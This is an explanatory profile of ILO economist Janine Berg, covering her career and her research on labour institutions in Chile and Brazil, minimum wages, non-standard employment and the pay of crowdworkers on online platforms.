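# Janine Berg: labour economist at the International Labour Organization

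## Who is Janine Berg, and what posts has she held?

Janine Berg is a labour economist at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. She joined in 2002 and is now a senior economist in Geneva. She first researched wage inequality in Chile and has since studied non-standard employment (work outside a permanent, full-time, direct employment relationship), digital labour platforms (online services that match workers with paid tasks) and generative AI.

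Most of this work concerns labour market institutions, meaning the laws, policies and practices that shape pay and conditions, such as minimum wages, collective bargaining, employment contracts and unemployment benefits. Berg studies the economic effects of labour laws. She also advises the ILO's members on creating jobs and improving working conditions, according to *Janine Berg*, a biography from the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

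People outside labour economics mostly know Berg from the debate about AI and jobs. In UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, an interview with the UN's information centre for Western Europe, she said that ILO research did not suggest a "jobs apocalypse" and that at most 2.3% of the world's jobs had the potential for full automation. That figure describes what the technology could do and is not a forecast of layoffs, but it is easy to quote because it is a single worldwide number from a UN agency. In February 2024, Berg also spoke on a panel about AI's human impact at World AI Cannes, an AI industry event.

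Economists, though, have mostly cited other work. On EconPapers' *Details about Janine Marie Berg*, a 2016 paper on people who do small online tasks has the most citations, with 66. An edited book on labour market institutions has 42, a 2010 paper on Brazil has 26, and the 2023 paper on generative AI has 17. These counts come from an economics index, so they probably miss much of the readership in law, sociology and computing. The AI paper has also had less time to collect citations.

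### The ILO and its publications

The Treaty of Versailles created the ILO in 1919, and the organisation became a specialised agency of the UN in 1946. Unusually, governments share control of it with employers and workers. According to the ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019), a guide to the organisation's standards, each of the 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Every delegate has a vote, so a country's worker delegate can vote against that country's government. Between conferences, a Governing Body of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members guides the organisation.

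The International Labour Office is the Organization's secretariat, with headquarters in Geneva and field offices in more than 40 countries. Berg is on its staff. In some biographies her employer is listed as the Organization and in others as the Office, but the difference doesn't reflect a change of job.

The ILO's best-known products are its labour standards. A Convention is an international treaty, while a Recommendation gives non-binding guidance. To make either, the Governing Body first puts a subject on the Conference's agenda, and the Office writes a report comparing law and practice across the member states. Governments, employers and workers comment on the report. The Conference then normally discusses the subject at two successive sessions and adopts the text if two thirds of the votes are in favour. Member states must submit an adopted Convention to the competent national authority,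 usually parliament, but they need not ratify it, and it binds only those that do. According to *Summary description of ILO instruments*, from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO), the duty to submit is meant to start a democratic debate in each country.

Standards also leave much undecided. Those on minimum wages, for instance, require a country to have a system for setting a minimum but do not specify an amount. Economists in the Office can contribute research on how high the minimum should be and how raising it affects employment, but they have no vote on the result.

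Much of Berg's research has been published as ILO working papers, which carry their authors' names. Under the standard notice in ILO publications, authors alone are responsible for the opinions in signed studies, and publication is not an endorsement. Newspapers that report "the ILO's estimate" of jobs at risk from AI are therefore often reporting an estimate by ILO staff. Their wording is understandable, since Berg also speaks of "ILO research" in interviews.

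The ILO publishes flagship reports, such as the *World Employment and Social Outlook*, under its own name. By contrast with its other publications, readers can fairly take these as the considered view of the Office, though staff write them and the member states do not vote on the text. *Non-standard employment around the world*, a large report from 2016, also appeared under the ILO's name. Bruegel calls Berg the report's lead author, while Fairwork, a research project on platform work, calls her a co-author.

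The ILO as a whole takes an official position only when the Conference or the Governing Body adopts one. Even a report by the Director-General, who heads the organisation, is not an official position of the ILO. *A moment of choice* (2026), on using AI for decent work, is the Director-General's report to the 114th session of the Conference. It is an official document and an agenda item, but it does not commit any government, employer or union to anything.

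Berg's public statements often refer to "social dialogue", a term that reflects the ILO's structure. It means negotiation or consultation among governments, employers and workers, or between employers and workers alone. In the UNRIC interview, Berg gave works councils and collective agreements as formal examples, and teamwork with decentralised decisions as an informal one. She argued that workers know their own jobs best and can tell an employer which tasks a new tool could take over and what training people would need. She cited studies of Europe in which workers were more open to new technology where workplace consultation was stronger, above all in the Nordic countries, followed by Germany.

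That evidence is suggestive, but the Nordic countries also have generous unemployment benefits and retraining, which make new technology less frightening to workers whether or not anyone consults them. An ILO economist is also likely to recommend social dialogue, since the organisation itself works through it. But the practical argument about workers' knowledge does not depend on that loyalty, and seems the stronger of the two.

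### Training at the New School

Berg earned a doctorate in economics at the New School for Social Research in New York. RePEc's *Janine Marie Berg*, her profile in a large index of economics research, dates the degree to 2003, a year after she joined the ILO. She probably started the job before the university conferred the degree. The biographies from Bruegel and Fairwork don't give a year for the degree.

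The New School's economics department is one of the few in the United States strongly committed to heterodox economics. Its students read Keynes, Marx and the classical political economists alongside standard theory, and learn that the split of income between wages and profits depends partly on power and institutions. Lance Taylor, who taught there, was a leading figure in structuralist macroeconomics, whose models are built around each economy's particular institutions and class structure.

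Taylor also co-wrote Berg's earliest listed paper, *External Liberalization, Economic Performance, and Social Policy* (2000), a 59-page working paper for the New School's centre for economic policy analysis. It was about external liberalisation, the most important change in developing countries' economic policy at the time. In *External Liberalization, Economic Performance, and Distribution in Latin America and Elsewhere*, Taylor defined external liberalisation as the drastic lowering or removal of barriers to almost all international trade and movements of capital.

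Berg and Taylor were entering a debate about whether free trade reduces inequality in poor countries. They cite the Stolper–Samuelson theorem of 1941, which gives a reason to expect that it does. When a country with many unskilled workers and few skilled ones opens to trade, foreigners buy the goods that its unskilled workers make, and the price of those goods rises. Producers expand and bid up unskilled wages, while imports undercut the industries that rely on skilled labour, so the wage gap should narrow. Adrian Wood, whom they also cite, found that the gap had narrowed in East Asia in the 1960s and 1970s but had widened in Latin America from the mid-1980s.

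A second doubt concerned employment. In their 1998 article *Trade Liberalisation in Developing Economies*, cited in *External Liberalization, Economic Performance, and Social Policy*, Ocampo and Taylor argued that the macroeconomic case for liberalisation rests on Say's Law, the assumption that supply creates its own demand, so the economy as a whole never runs short of buyers. Workers who lose their jobs to imports find other jobs if this assumption holds, but otherwise some stay unemployed or end up in worse jobs.

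Ocampo and Taylor also associated the joint opening of trade and capital markets with strong exchange rates and high interest rates. This could do harm because foreign money flows in and pushes up the currency, making exports more expensive and imports cheaper just as tariffs are falling.

The joint paper is the second chapter of *External liberalization, economic performance, and social policy* (Taylor 2001, Oxford University Press), ahead of studies of nine countries, from Argentina to Zimbabwe. The book stresses the negative effects of liberalisation on those countries and recommends policies in response. Three of its cases, Mexico, South Korea and Russia, had severe financial crises in the 1990s, so it is hard to separate the damage done by volatile capital from the effect of freer trade in goods. The cases therefore support a critique of opening everything at once better than a critique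 of trade itself.

Berg soon studied the distributional question in Chile. In a 2002 working paper, she and Dante Contreras examined the wage curve, the relation between local unemployment and wages, under the country's different political regimes from 1957 to 1996. The title of her 2004 chapter on the Chilean cosmetics industry, "Technology versus Trade versus Social Institutions", lists the rival explanations.

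### Posts at the ILO

Berg first worked at the ILO from 2002 to about 2008, in Geneva. The publisher's biography for Berg's *Miracle for Whom?* (2006), a book about Chilean workers under free trade, describes Berg as a labour economist at the International Labour Office who researches Latin American labour markets. In 2007 Berg, Christoph Ernst and Peter Auer published an article on employment policy in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Berg also worked on questions beyond Latin America. In 2005 Auer, Berg and Ibrahim Coulibaly examined whether a stable workforce is good for productivity in an article for the ILO's journal, the *International Labour Review*. That article is an early sign of Berg's later interest in employment contracts.

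From 2008 to 2011 Berg was an employment specialist in the ILO's office in Brazil. Fairwork and *Janine Berg*, a speaker's biography from the Milken Institute, an American think tank, both give these years. During the posting she wrote "Laws or luck?", a 2010 paper on why formal employment had risen in Brazil over the previous decade. In 2012 she published an article on low-paid work in Brazil with Adriana Fontes and Valéria Pero.

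Berg's next post, in the ILO's Inclusive Labour Markets, Labour Relations and Working Conditions Branch (INWORK), is harder to date. Fairwork's biography lists her there "since 2002", but she cannot have been there the whole time, because it also places her in Brazil for several of those years. The biography probably dates from late 2016 or 2017, since it calls a February 2015 book her latest and the report on non-standard employment recent. The Milken Institute names the same branch, but its wording is so close to Fairwork's that the two probably share a source and should not count as independent confirmation.

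Berg had probably joined INWORK by about 2016, some time after her period in Brazil. Her publications from 2015 and 2016 are consistent with work in that branch: an edited book on institutions and inequality, a survey of online task workers, and a paper with Mariya Aleksynska on why firms in developing countries hire temporary labour.

Berg's Bruegel biography places her in the ILO's Research Department. It is undated but features a paper first published in 2022, so she had moved there by about then, and could have done so at any time from roughly 2017. The biography lists her current focus as digital labour platforms and algorithmic management, the use of software for managers' tasks such as assigning work and rating workers. The Great Transition Initiative's *Janine Berg* lists the same focus but names no department.

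Berg's publications from the early 2020s cover more subjects than her biographies suggest. With Sergei Soares, she wrote about who kept and who lost work during the COVID-19 pandemic and, in 2023, about whether trade unions had saved lives in the United States. Her study of generative AI with Paweł Gmyrek and David Bescond also appeared that year.

These dates rely heavily on the RePEc list, which has large gaps. It stops at 2023 and omits both *Miracle for Whom?* and the report on non-standard employment, so a year missing from the list doesn't mean Berg did no work that year. CitEc uses the same list to calculate her 252 citations and h-index of 8 (eight works with at least eight citations each), so these totals are best read as minimums.

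### Outside appointments

Outside the ILO, Berg was a member of the Excellence Network of Future of Work and Inclusive Growth, a project run by Bruegel, which works on European economic policy. The project led to a paper with Francis Green, Laura Nurski and David Spencer on whether European industrial relations could handle the risks that digital technology poses to job quality. Bruegel issued it in 2022, and the *European Journal of Industrial Relations* published it in 2023.

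Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, scores digital labour platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its website has a biography of Berg, but it doesn't give a title or dates for her role there, so it is weak evidence for anything more than an association.

Berg's newest appointment is to a panel on AI. *Janine Berg*, from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), lists her as a member of the Scientific Panel on AI and Economic Inclusion. IPIE is an independent scientific organisation in Switzerland that assesses threats such as disinformation and biased AI for policymakers, companies and civil society. It announced a panel on AI, economic development and inclusion in *World Leaders Must Deliver on Global Transparency Standards at Paris AI Summit*, a press release of 5 February 2025, so Berg presumably joined in 2025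 or later.

According to IPIE's *Our Scientific Panels*, such panels reach consensus through meetings, online consultation and peer review. They can commission synthesis reports, which pool the results of many studies, and technical reports on narrower questions of method.

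## What did Berg's research on labour market institutions and inequality argue?

In her research on Chile and Brazil, Berg argued that what workers gain from trade and growth depends heavily on labour market institutions. She also argued that poor countries can afford these institutions, which many economists doubted. The evidence that these institutions reduce inequality is stronger than the evidence that they don't harm employment.

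### Trade and low-skilled workers in Chile

Chile began opening its economy in 1974, the year after a military coup. The Stolper–Samuelson theorem implied that this would narrow the pay gap between skilled and low-skilled workers. Income inequality rose instead, and in *Miracle for Whom?* Berg tries to explain why.

The prediction depends on industries employing low-skilled and skilled workers in different proportions. Suppose fruit packing uses nine low-skilled workers for each skilled one, while machinery uses equal numbers. Trade raises foreign demand for fruit, and cheap imports close a machinery plant with ten workers of each kind. To hire all ten skilled workers at the old proportions, the packers would also need 90 low-skilled workers, but the plant has released only ten. Packers therefore bid up the pay of low-skilled workers, while skilled workers have to accept lower pay.

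Berg studied two Chilean industries, cosmetics and agro-industry, partly through interviews. The cosmetics industry had about 50 companies and grew by an average of 8% a year in real terms in the late 1990s, so a shrinking market can't explain the pressure on its workers. Berg argued that foreign competition forced Chilean firms to cut prices to keep their market share, which reduced their profits. Firms made up the loss by changing how many people they employed ("numerical flexibility") and adjusting pay ("wage flexibility"), which weak labour institutions since the coup allowed them to do. The burden fell on low-skilled workers because they were poorly organised and easy to replace.

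Berg concluded that in agro-industry, moving from raw crops into higher-value products was not enough to help workers when firms relied on temporary labour. Her conclusion casts doubt on the common advice that poor countries should upgrade their exports and expect better jobs to follow.

Two case studies can show how firms responded to competition, but not how much that response contributed to Chile's inequality compared with other causes, such as technology that favoured skilled workers. Later statistical work supports part of Berg's account. In *Costs and Benefits of Trade Shocks*, César, Falcone and Gasparini compared local labour markets in Chile between 1996 and 2006. Where competition from Chinese imports grew most, informal work increased, especially among young and unskilled workers, and these groups' relative pay fell. However, the study covers a later period and compares areas by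 their exposure to trade, not by labour law.

### The wage curve

Berg and Dante Contreras took a broader view of Chilean pay by studying the wage curve, a relationship in which pay is lower when unemployment is higher. Economists usually express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in pay that goes with a 1% change in the unemployment rate.

Berg and Contreras (2002), in *Political-Economic Regime and the Wage Curve*, rejected the existence of a wage curve in Santiago for 1957 to 1973, when Chile pursued inward-led development. For 1974 to 1996 they found an elasticity of −0.08, which means that pay is about 5% lower when unemployment is 10% than when it is 5%. In the version they published in 2004, they judged this similar to the usual estimates for other countries, which range from −0.07 to −0.10.

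The effect of unemployment on pay varied widely between groups. After the reforms, a doubling of unemployment cut women's pay three times as much as men's. People without a university education also lost more than others, as did public sector workers, whose jobs might be expected to be sheltered. Informal workers' pay did not fall. Berg and Contreras therefore doubted the common idea that informal work absorbs people who lose formal jobs, since an influx of workers should have driven informal pay down.

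The evidence for a wage curve in the later period seems fairly strong. García and Granados, in *La Curva de Salarios en Chile*, a working paper from Chile's central bank, also found one from the 1990s onwards, with an elasticity of −0.04 for local unemployment and −0.13 for unemployment in a worker's own industry. The curve's cause is harder to establish because Chile opened to trade, privatised state firms and weakened labour rights in the same period, and comparing two political regimes can't separate the effects of these changes.

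### Does labour regulation hold back poor countries?

Many economists thought that developing countries had too much labour regulation. They argued that a high minimum wage keeps firms from hiring the least productive workers, and that high dismissal costs make employers cautious about hiring anyone. Few people in poor countries can afford to stay unemployed, so those whom firms don't hire take informal work, without legal protection or social security. On this view, regulation protects people who already have good jobs at the expense of those who don't. Storm and Capaldo, who reject this argument, describe its policy advice as putting job creation first and leaving the market alone.

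Serious evidence supported this view. *Who Benefits from Labor Market Regulations?*, a study of Chile by Montenegro and Pagés, noted that many studies had found that minimum wages harmed teenagers and young workers, though the subject remained controversial. The most striking result came from Brazil, whose 1988 Constitution had greatly strengthened labour rights. It cut the working week from 48 to 44 hours, raised overtime pay from 1.2 to 1.5 times the normal wage, and raised the penalty for dismissal without just cause from 10% to 40% of the worker's severance fund. Employers pay 8% of salary into this fund each month, so after five years, ignoring interest, it holds 4.8 months' pay. The penalty for dismissing a worker at that point therefore rose from about half a month's pay to almost two months'.

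Bosch, Goni and Maloney (2007), in *The determinants of rising informality in Brazil*, studied how workers moved between formal work, informal work and unemployment from 1983 to 2002. They attributed 76% of the rise in informality to the strengthened labour rights and 21% to trade liberalisation. The effect came mostly from less hiring into formal jobs, as one would expect if employers feared dismissal costs.

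In *In Defence of Labour Market Institutions* (2008), a book they edited, Berg and David Kucera challenged the general view that labour regulation harms economic performance. They argued that the evidence for this view was weak and that labour institutions matter for development. Some chapters concern measurement. Sangheon Lee and Deirdre McCann, for instance, examined indexes of how "rigid" a country's working hours are, and compared legal texts with the hours people actually work. Where employers ignore the law, its strictness is a poor measure of how much it constrains businesses.

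Other chapters in Berg and Kucera's book discuss what institutions contribute. Irmgard Nübler treated training in Africa as a trust game between firm and worker. A firm that pays for general skills may lose the worker to a competitor, and a worker who pays for them may never earn a higher wage. Both may therefore decline to invest in training that would benefit both, unless some institution makes the bargain credible. Berg and Matthew Salerno wrote about the origins of unemployment insurance and whether it suits developing countries.

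Berg also made the argument about measurement against the World Bank's Employing Workers indicator, which rated countries on the difficulty of hiring and firing and the rigidity of working hours. She and Sandrine Cazes were among its early critics. According to Aleksynska and Cazes (2016), the indicator underwent an independent evaluation in 2008, and a consultative group examined it in 2011. The Bank stopped using it in the overall Ease of Doing Business score but kept collecting the data. The disagreement continued over the successor index. In *From Doing Business to B-Ready*, trade unions urged the Bank in 2024 to remove labour from that index altogether.

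Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, reviewed the wider research, and his conclusions partly support Berg and Kucera. In *Labor Market Institutions Around the World*, he found that labour institutions reduce inequality in earnings and incomes, but that their effects on employment and unemployment are unclear. In *Labor Regulations, Unions, and Social Protection in Developing Countries*, he called cross-country results on regulation and growth inconclusive. This weakens confident claims that regulation slows growth, but a particular rule, such as a severe penalty for dismissing workers, could still do damage that a comparison of countries would miss.

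### Why formal employment grew in Brazil

Brazil in the 2000s was a good place to test the argument because formal jobs and the minimum wage rose together. The formal share of employment fell from 46.4% in 1992 to 43.9% in 1999, then rose to 49.6% in 2008. In *Laws or luck?*, Berg (2010) asked whether government policy was responsible for the increase. She offered five explanations but did not estimate how much each had contributed.

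Berg's explanation began with the economy. Brazil devalued its currency in 1999, which made exports cheaper abroad and protected domestic producers from imports. Formal manufacturing jobs had fallen by 1.9% a year in the 1990s, but grew by 5.2% a year between 2000 and 2008. Overall growth was only one percentage point a year higher than before, too little to explain the change by itself, so Berg emphasized the kind of growth, in which poorer households gained more and bought more goods from formal firms. UNU-WIDER, a UN research institute, later reported that the cheaper currency had raised formal employment.

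There were also fewer young people looking for work, and young people often start in precarious jobs. Birth rates had fallen, and teenagers were staying in school longer. The share of 15- to 17-year-olds not attending school fell from some 40% in 1992 to about 18% in 2007.

A 1996 law known as Simples made it cheaper to be a formal business by letting small firms pay several taxes on one form and at reduced rates. Berg cited a study by Monteiro and Assunção, who compared eligible retail firms with firms in sectors that the law excluded and found that the law had raised formal licensing by 13 percentage points. The comparison group makes this some of the best evidence in the paper. The finding also partly supports the other side, since it shows that firms respond to the cost of being formal. Berg argued for cutting the taxes and paperwork while keeping the labour protections.

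Labour inspection improved too, though the number of inspectors stayed at about 3,000. The government tied part of inspectors' pay to targets such as registering workers, and formed teams to deal with industry-wide problems. Inspections led to the registration of 669,000 workers in 2008, up from 268,000 in 1996. Most of these workers were in firms that were already formal, so inspection did less for people in unregistered businesses.

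The shoemakers' business association in Nova Serrana, a small city in Minas Gerais, took another approach. It arranged training courses for firms that agreed to comply with the law, and negotiated a grace period with the inspectors. The number of registered workers in the cluster rose from 3,121 in 1995 to 12,490 in 2005. Berg suggested that firms like these can afford to obey the law if they first get help to become more productive.

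Her last explanation was greater awareness of the law. The 1988 Constitution gave domestic workers the minimum wage, paid leave and other rights, which made them more expensive to employ legally. Higher costs alone would have been expected to reduce registration, but the share of domestic workers who were registered rose from 19.4% in 1992 to 26.0% in 1999, while formal employment as a whole was declining. Berg thought that employers had become more careful and workers better able to claim their rights. Still, about 73% of domestic workers were unregistered in 2008.

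Berg argued against Bosch and colleagues that if strict rules had caused informality in the 1990s, looser rules should explain the recovery, but the minimum wage nearly doubled in real terms during the 2000s. She also pointed out that the government had held wages down in the 1990s, which offset some of the new costs under the Constitution. Her argument works well against the claim that formal jobs can't grow under strict labour law. It is weaker against Bosch and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with dismissal costs, overtime and union power. Those could have discouraged hiring in both decades, with strong demand outweighing them in the 2000s.

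Berg's answer to the question in the title also seems to give policy too much credit. She classed only the fall in the number of young people as luck, but the 2000s also brought a worldwide boom in commodities, which Brazil exports and whose prices its government doesn't control. By contrast, *Evidence on Labor Market Policies and Implications for Brazil*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, attributes the decline in informality mainly to rising education and adds that progress has since stalled. Berg discussed how schooling kept teenagers out of the labour market, but not whether it made adults easier to employ formally.

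Berg's 2012 article on Brazil was about low pay. Formal jobs can still pay badly, and close to 15% of the country's formal workforce earned just the minimum wage.

### How a minimum wage changes the distribution of income

Berg brought these themes together in *Labour Markets, Institutions and Inequality* (2015), an edited volume with case studies from rich and developing countries. Its central claim is that collective bargaining, employment rules and social protection play an important part in distributing income fairly, and that many countries have let them weaken and others never built them. Berg explained the reasoning in *The Future of Work*, a magazine column from about the same time. An individual worker usually needs the job more than the employer needs that worker, and labour law lets the two bargain on more equal terms.

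Brazil's minimum wage shows how such an institution can work. It rose about 92% after inflation between 2000 and 2010, from 266 to 510 reais a month. Output per person grew by roughly 25% between 1999 and 2008. Incomes tied to the minimum wage therefore grew much faster than the average Brazilian's, and their share of total income rose.

Brazil's minimum wage influenced the incomes of many more people than the formal workers who earned exactly that amount. Some employers set higher salaries as multiples of the minimum. These salaries were an exception to its equalising effect, since a salary fixed at five minimum wages rises by five times as many reais. Informal workers used the minimum as a reference in negotiations, which economists call the lighthouse effect, and in 2005 about 20% of informal employees earned exactly the minimum. The government also paid a benefit equal to the minimum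 wage to very poor people who were elderly or disabled.

Brazil's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, fell from 0.59 in 1999 to 0.54 in 2008. Berg cited an estimate by IPEA, a government research institute, that the minimum wage accounted for 66% of the fall in inequality between 2000 and 2008. Pensions accounted for 16%, the cash-transfer programme Bolsa Família for 12% and the benefit for elderly and disabled people for 6%. On those figures, the minimum wage lowered the coefficient by about 0.03.

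That is a large effect for one policy, but it is probably an upper estimate. Employers in a growing economy might have raised low wages somewhat even without a higher minimum. A minimum wage also does little for families in which nobody has paid work. Bolsa Família reached about a quarter of the population, but it paid an average of only 80 reais a month per family. Berg's later chapter in the 2015 volume was about income support for the unemployed and the poor. Such support can affect wages too, because people with some income can afford to turn down the worst offers.

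### Non-standard employment and key workers

Berg then led the writing of *Non-standard employment around the world* (2016), which extended the argument from pay to contracts. The ILO report divides non-standard employment into four groups:

- temporary employment, including casual work
- part-time and on-call work
- agency work and other arrangements with more than one employer or contracting party
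- disguised employment and dependent self-employment, in which people are self-employed on paper but depend on one client much as an employee does

Work through digital platforms can fall into several of these groups. Non-standard work is much more common in some countries than in others. Casual workers made up nearly two thirds of wage employment in India and Bangladesh, and about a quarter of employees in Australia. At the end of 2015, 2.5% of employees in Britain were on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no minimum hours.

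The report recommends closing gaps in the law, strengthening collective bargaining and adapting social security to people with irregular jobs. It does not recommend banning such work, which suits some people and some businesses. Equal treatment is central to its approach. If temporary workers cost less only because they have fewer rights, a firm has a reason to use them for permanent work.

Berg also coordinated the technical work on *The value of essential work* (2023), the ILO's flagship report on the people who kept societies running during the COVID-19 pandemic. It defines key workers as those who provide essential goods and services, most of whom had to leave home to do so. They belong to eight occupational groups: health, food, retail, security, cleaning and sanitation, transport, manual work, and technical and clerical work. They make up 52% of the workforce worldwide and 34% in high-income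 countries. The category is so large partly because it includes farmers, who are numerous in poor countries.

Key employees earned 26% less than other employees on average, and 29% were low-paid, meaning they earned less than two thirds of the median hourly wage. Education and experience accounted for about two thirds of the pay gap. The remaining third fits Berg's view that bargaining power helps set pay, though it may also reflect differences between jobs that the data did not capture. Key workers also died at higher rates than others during the pandemic, and transport workers faced the greatest risk.

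## How did Berg come to study platform work, and what did the research find?

Berg came to platform work through research on contracts and job security. Most digital labour platforms class their workers as self-employed, so those workers have no right to the minimum wage or overtime pay. Yet the platforms also set many of the terms of the work. Berg's surveys of people who do small tasks online found low pay and much unpaid time, though such surveys can't give precise figures for the whole workforce.

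### From temporary contracts to online tasks

Berg and Mariya Aleksynska had found that a few firms account for much of the temporary work in developing countries. In a sample covering 135 countries, 1% of firms had 30% of the temporary employees. In *Income security in the on-demand economy* (2016), Berg pointed to a similar pattern on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where 1% of clients posted more than half of the work by value. The founder of Casting Words, an audio transcription company of the kind that would once have employed trained staff, said its entire workforce was on Mechanical Turk.

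Berg also recognised an old argument for leaving such work unregulated, namely that people do it for pocket money. In 1958 an executive at Kelly Girl, an American temp agency, described its typical worker as a bored housewife who might want a new fur coat. But in a study from the early 1960s, 75% of women temps said they worked mainly to earn money, and only 15% said they did so out of boredom. Similarly, in Berg's survey of online workers, 37% said the tasks were their main source of income, and fewer than 15% did them mainly for enjoyment or leisure.

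Berg called the market for platform work "platform-regulated". Platforms decide who can join, what information each side sees and whether to step in when a client refuses to pay. So in her view, the lack of government rules didn't make it a free exchange between independent parties.

### How a crowdwork task works

Crowdwork means small online tasks offered through a platform to a large, dispersed group of workers. One task on Mechanical Turk in 2017 was to type out the address and other details from a photograph of a shop receipt.

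A client with thousands of receipts uploads the images and sets a price for each. The platform adds a fee, which in 2016 ranged from 20% to 45% of the cost of a job. The client can limit the task to certain countries, or to workers whose past clients accepted at least 95% of their work. A worker finds the task in the listings, reads the instructions, types in the details from the receipt and submits them. The client then accepts the work and pays, or rejects it and pays nothing.

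Checking each receipt by hand would be expensive, so a client might give the same receipt to three people and program the software to accept the answer that two of them share. If two people misread a smudged number in the same way and the third reads it correctly, the software rejects the correct answer. The third worker loses the payment, often without an explanation, and too many rejections can shut a worker out of future tasks. One large client told the researcher Lilly Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task paid.

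This is an example of algorithmic management, in which software does the work of managers. In *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) called it a defining feature of digital labour platforms, including taxi and food delivery platforms. Workers find its decisions hard to challenge because they deal with a system instead of a supervisor, and companies rarely disclose how the system works.

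### What crowdworkers earned

For the 2016 study, Berg used a survey the ILO carried out in November and December 2015. It had 1,167 valid responses, 814 from Mechanical Turk and 353 from CrowdFlower, a platform with workers in many countries. The Mechanical Turk group consisted of 686 people in the United States and 128 in India. Of these workers, 677 also answered a second questionnaire about their work history and finances.

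The 2018 report added a survey from February to May 2017, with 2,350 valid responses from 75 countries. The survey covered workers on Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. Berg wrote the report with Marianne Furrer and Uma Rani of the ILO, Ellie Harmon of Encountering Tech and Six Silberman of IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union. The pay figures come from the ILO's own surveys rather than from the union, which has an interest in how governments regulate platforms.

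Both surveys asked people what they earned in a typical week, how long they spent on paid tasks, and how long they spent on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks and taking qualification tests. Berg and colleagues calculated these hourly earnings for 2017, in US dollars:

| Platform | Median, paid time only | Median, all time | Mean, paid time only | Mean, all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
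| Mechanical Turk, United States | 7.50 | 5.63 | 8.51 | 6.54 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 2.14 | 1.67 | 3.40 | 2.53 |
| Prolific | 4.55 | 3.56 | 5.45 | 4.26 |
| Clickworker | 3.19 | 2.13 | 4.49 | 3.19 |
| Microworkers | 1.60 | 1.01 | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| CrowdFlower | 1.50 | 1.11 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| All five platforms | 3.00 | 2.16 | 4.43 | 3.31 |

The average worker in 2017 spent 20 unpaid minutes for every hour of paid work. Someone who searches for 20 minutes and then earns $6 from an hour of tasks makes $6 in 80 minutes, or $4.50 an hour, a quarter less than the paid rate. Counting unpaid time raised the share of American workers on Mechanical Turk who earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour from 48% to 64%.

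Mean hourly pay for all workers, counting unpaid time, was $4.26 in 2015 and $3.31 in 2017. This doesn't show that pay fell, because Americans on Mechanical Turk, who earned the most, were 59% of the first sample and 10% of the second. Their mean pay rose from $5.56 to $6.54.

Dollar figures also exaggerate the gap between countries. Adjusted for price differences, average hourly pay on Mechanical Turk in 2017 was about 1.3 times as high for Indian workers as for Americans, although the medians were almost equal.

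Workers had other complaints besides low pay. In 2017, 88% wanted more crowdwork than they had. Almost nine in ten had had work rejected or payment refused, and only 12% thought all their rejections were justified. Still, only 7% were dissatisfied with crowdwork overall. Many valued working from home, and 10% had a health condition that limited the paid work they could do. People who disliked crowdwork may also have quit before the survey reached them.

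### How reliable are the surveys?

The researchers could not draw a random sample because there is no register of crowdworkers. Instead, they posted the questionnaires on the platforms as paid tasks, at different times of day, and surveyed whoever responded. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that people who wanted to voice an opinion were probably more likely to take part, so the surveys may have overstated discontent.

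The entry rules probably had the opposite effect. On Mechanical Turk, respondents needed an acceptance rate of at least 95% and 500 completed tasks, so beginners and people with many rejections couldn't take part. Americans on the platform had 1% of their work rejected on average, compared with 15% for Clickworker users, but the entry rule kept that figure low. The researchers also excluded 29% of the 2017 participants for incomplete answers, inattention or multiple entries. That probably improved the data, but it removed 48% of participants in Africa, compared with 18% in Northern America.

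Workers reported their own earnings and hours, and few people keep exact records of time spent searching. Hara and colleagues, whose study the 2018 report cites, instead used a plug-in to log the activity of about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers over two years. Counting unpaid time, they found a median of around $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. People who use a plug-in may not be typical either, but the result suggests that the ILO surveys did not understate pay.

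Workers' household finances can improve even when their hourly pay is low. *Crowdworker economics in the gig economy* reports four surveys of American Mechanical Turk workers over six years. Their unemployment was far above the national level, but their employment and household incomes were improving, and fewer were doing crowdwork as the equivalent of a full-time job. That makes the low pay less alarming for many American workers, though the findings show little about those who still depended on the platform.

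### Should crowdworkers be employees?

In 2016 Berg argued that businesses or platforms should hire crowdworkers as employees. Employers could still pay by the task, at rates based on the average time it takes. If processing a receipt takes one minute, the rate at the American minimum wage would be about 12 cents. An employer who also had to pay for idle time would have a reason to plan the work better.

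Berg preferred this to a proposal by the New America Foundation, an American think tank, for accounts that follow workers from job to job. Each business would contribute a share of what a worker earned, whether or not the worker was an employee. Berg objected that the accounts would not address the main problem, irregular work. Chile already had individual unemployment accounts, but 59.9% of fixed-term workers who lost their jobs had contributed too little to receive a payment.

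Her claim that employment would also benefit businesses is less convincing. She cited an executive at Munchery, a meal delivery company, who said that hiring employees had raised labour costs by 20% to 30% but had more than paid for itself. Munchery needed reliable people in particular places at busy times, whereas many online tasks can go to anyone. Berg also expected a smaller, better-trained workforce, so some people who rely on crowdwork because they can't leave home might lose that work.

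The 2018 report still called for an end to misclassifying employees as self-employed, but many of its 18 criteria would also help people who really are self-employed. Platforms would pay at least the minimum wage where the worker lives, explain bad ratings and let workers contest non-payment.

### The dispute over Uber

Berg also criticised a well-known study that presented platform work more favourably. In *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners*, Hall and Krueger (2018) argued that drivers valued setting their own hours, often alongside another job, and used Uber to smooth their incomes. The New Republic reported that an early version put Uber drivers' earnings at $19.04 an hour, compared with $12.90 for taxi drivers and chauffeurs. In an Uber-sponsored survey used in the study, 79% of drivers preferred being contractors to being employees.

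Jonathan Hall worked for Uber and owned shares in it. Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist, was a paid consultant to the company when they wrote the first draft. They disclosed both ties in the working paper (Hall and Krueger, 2016), and Krueger had full discretion over the content of the original report.

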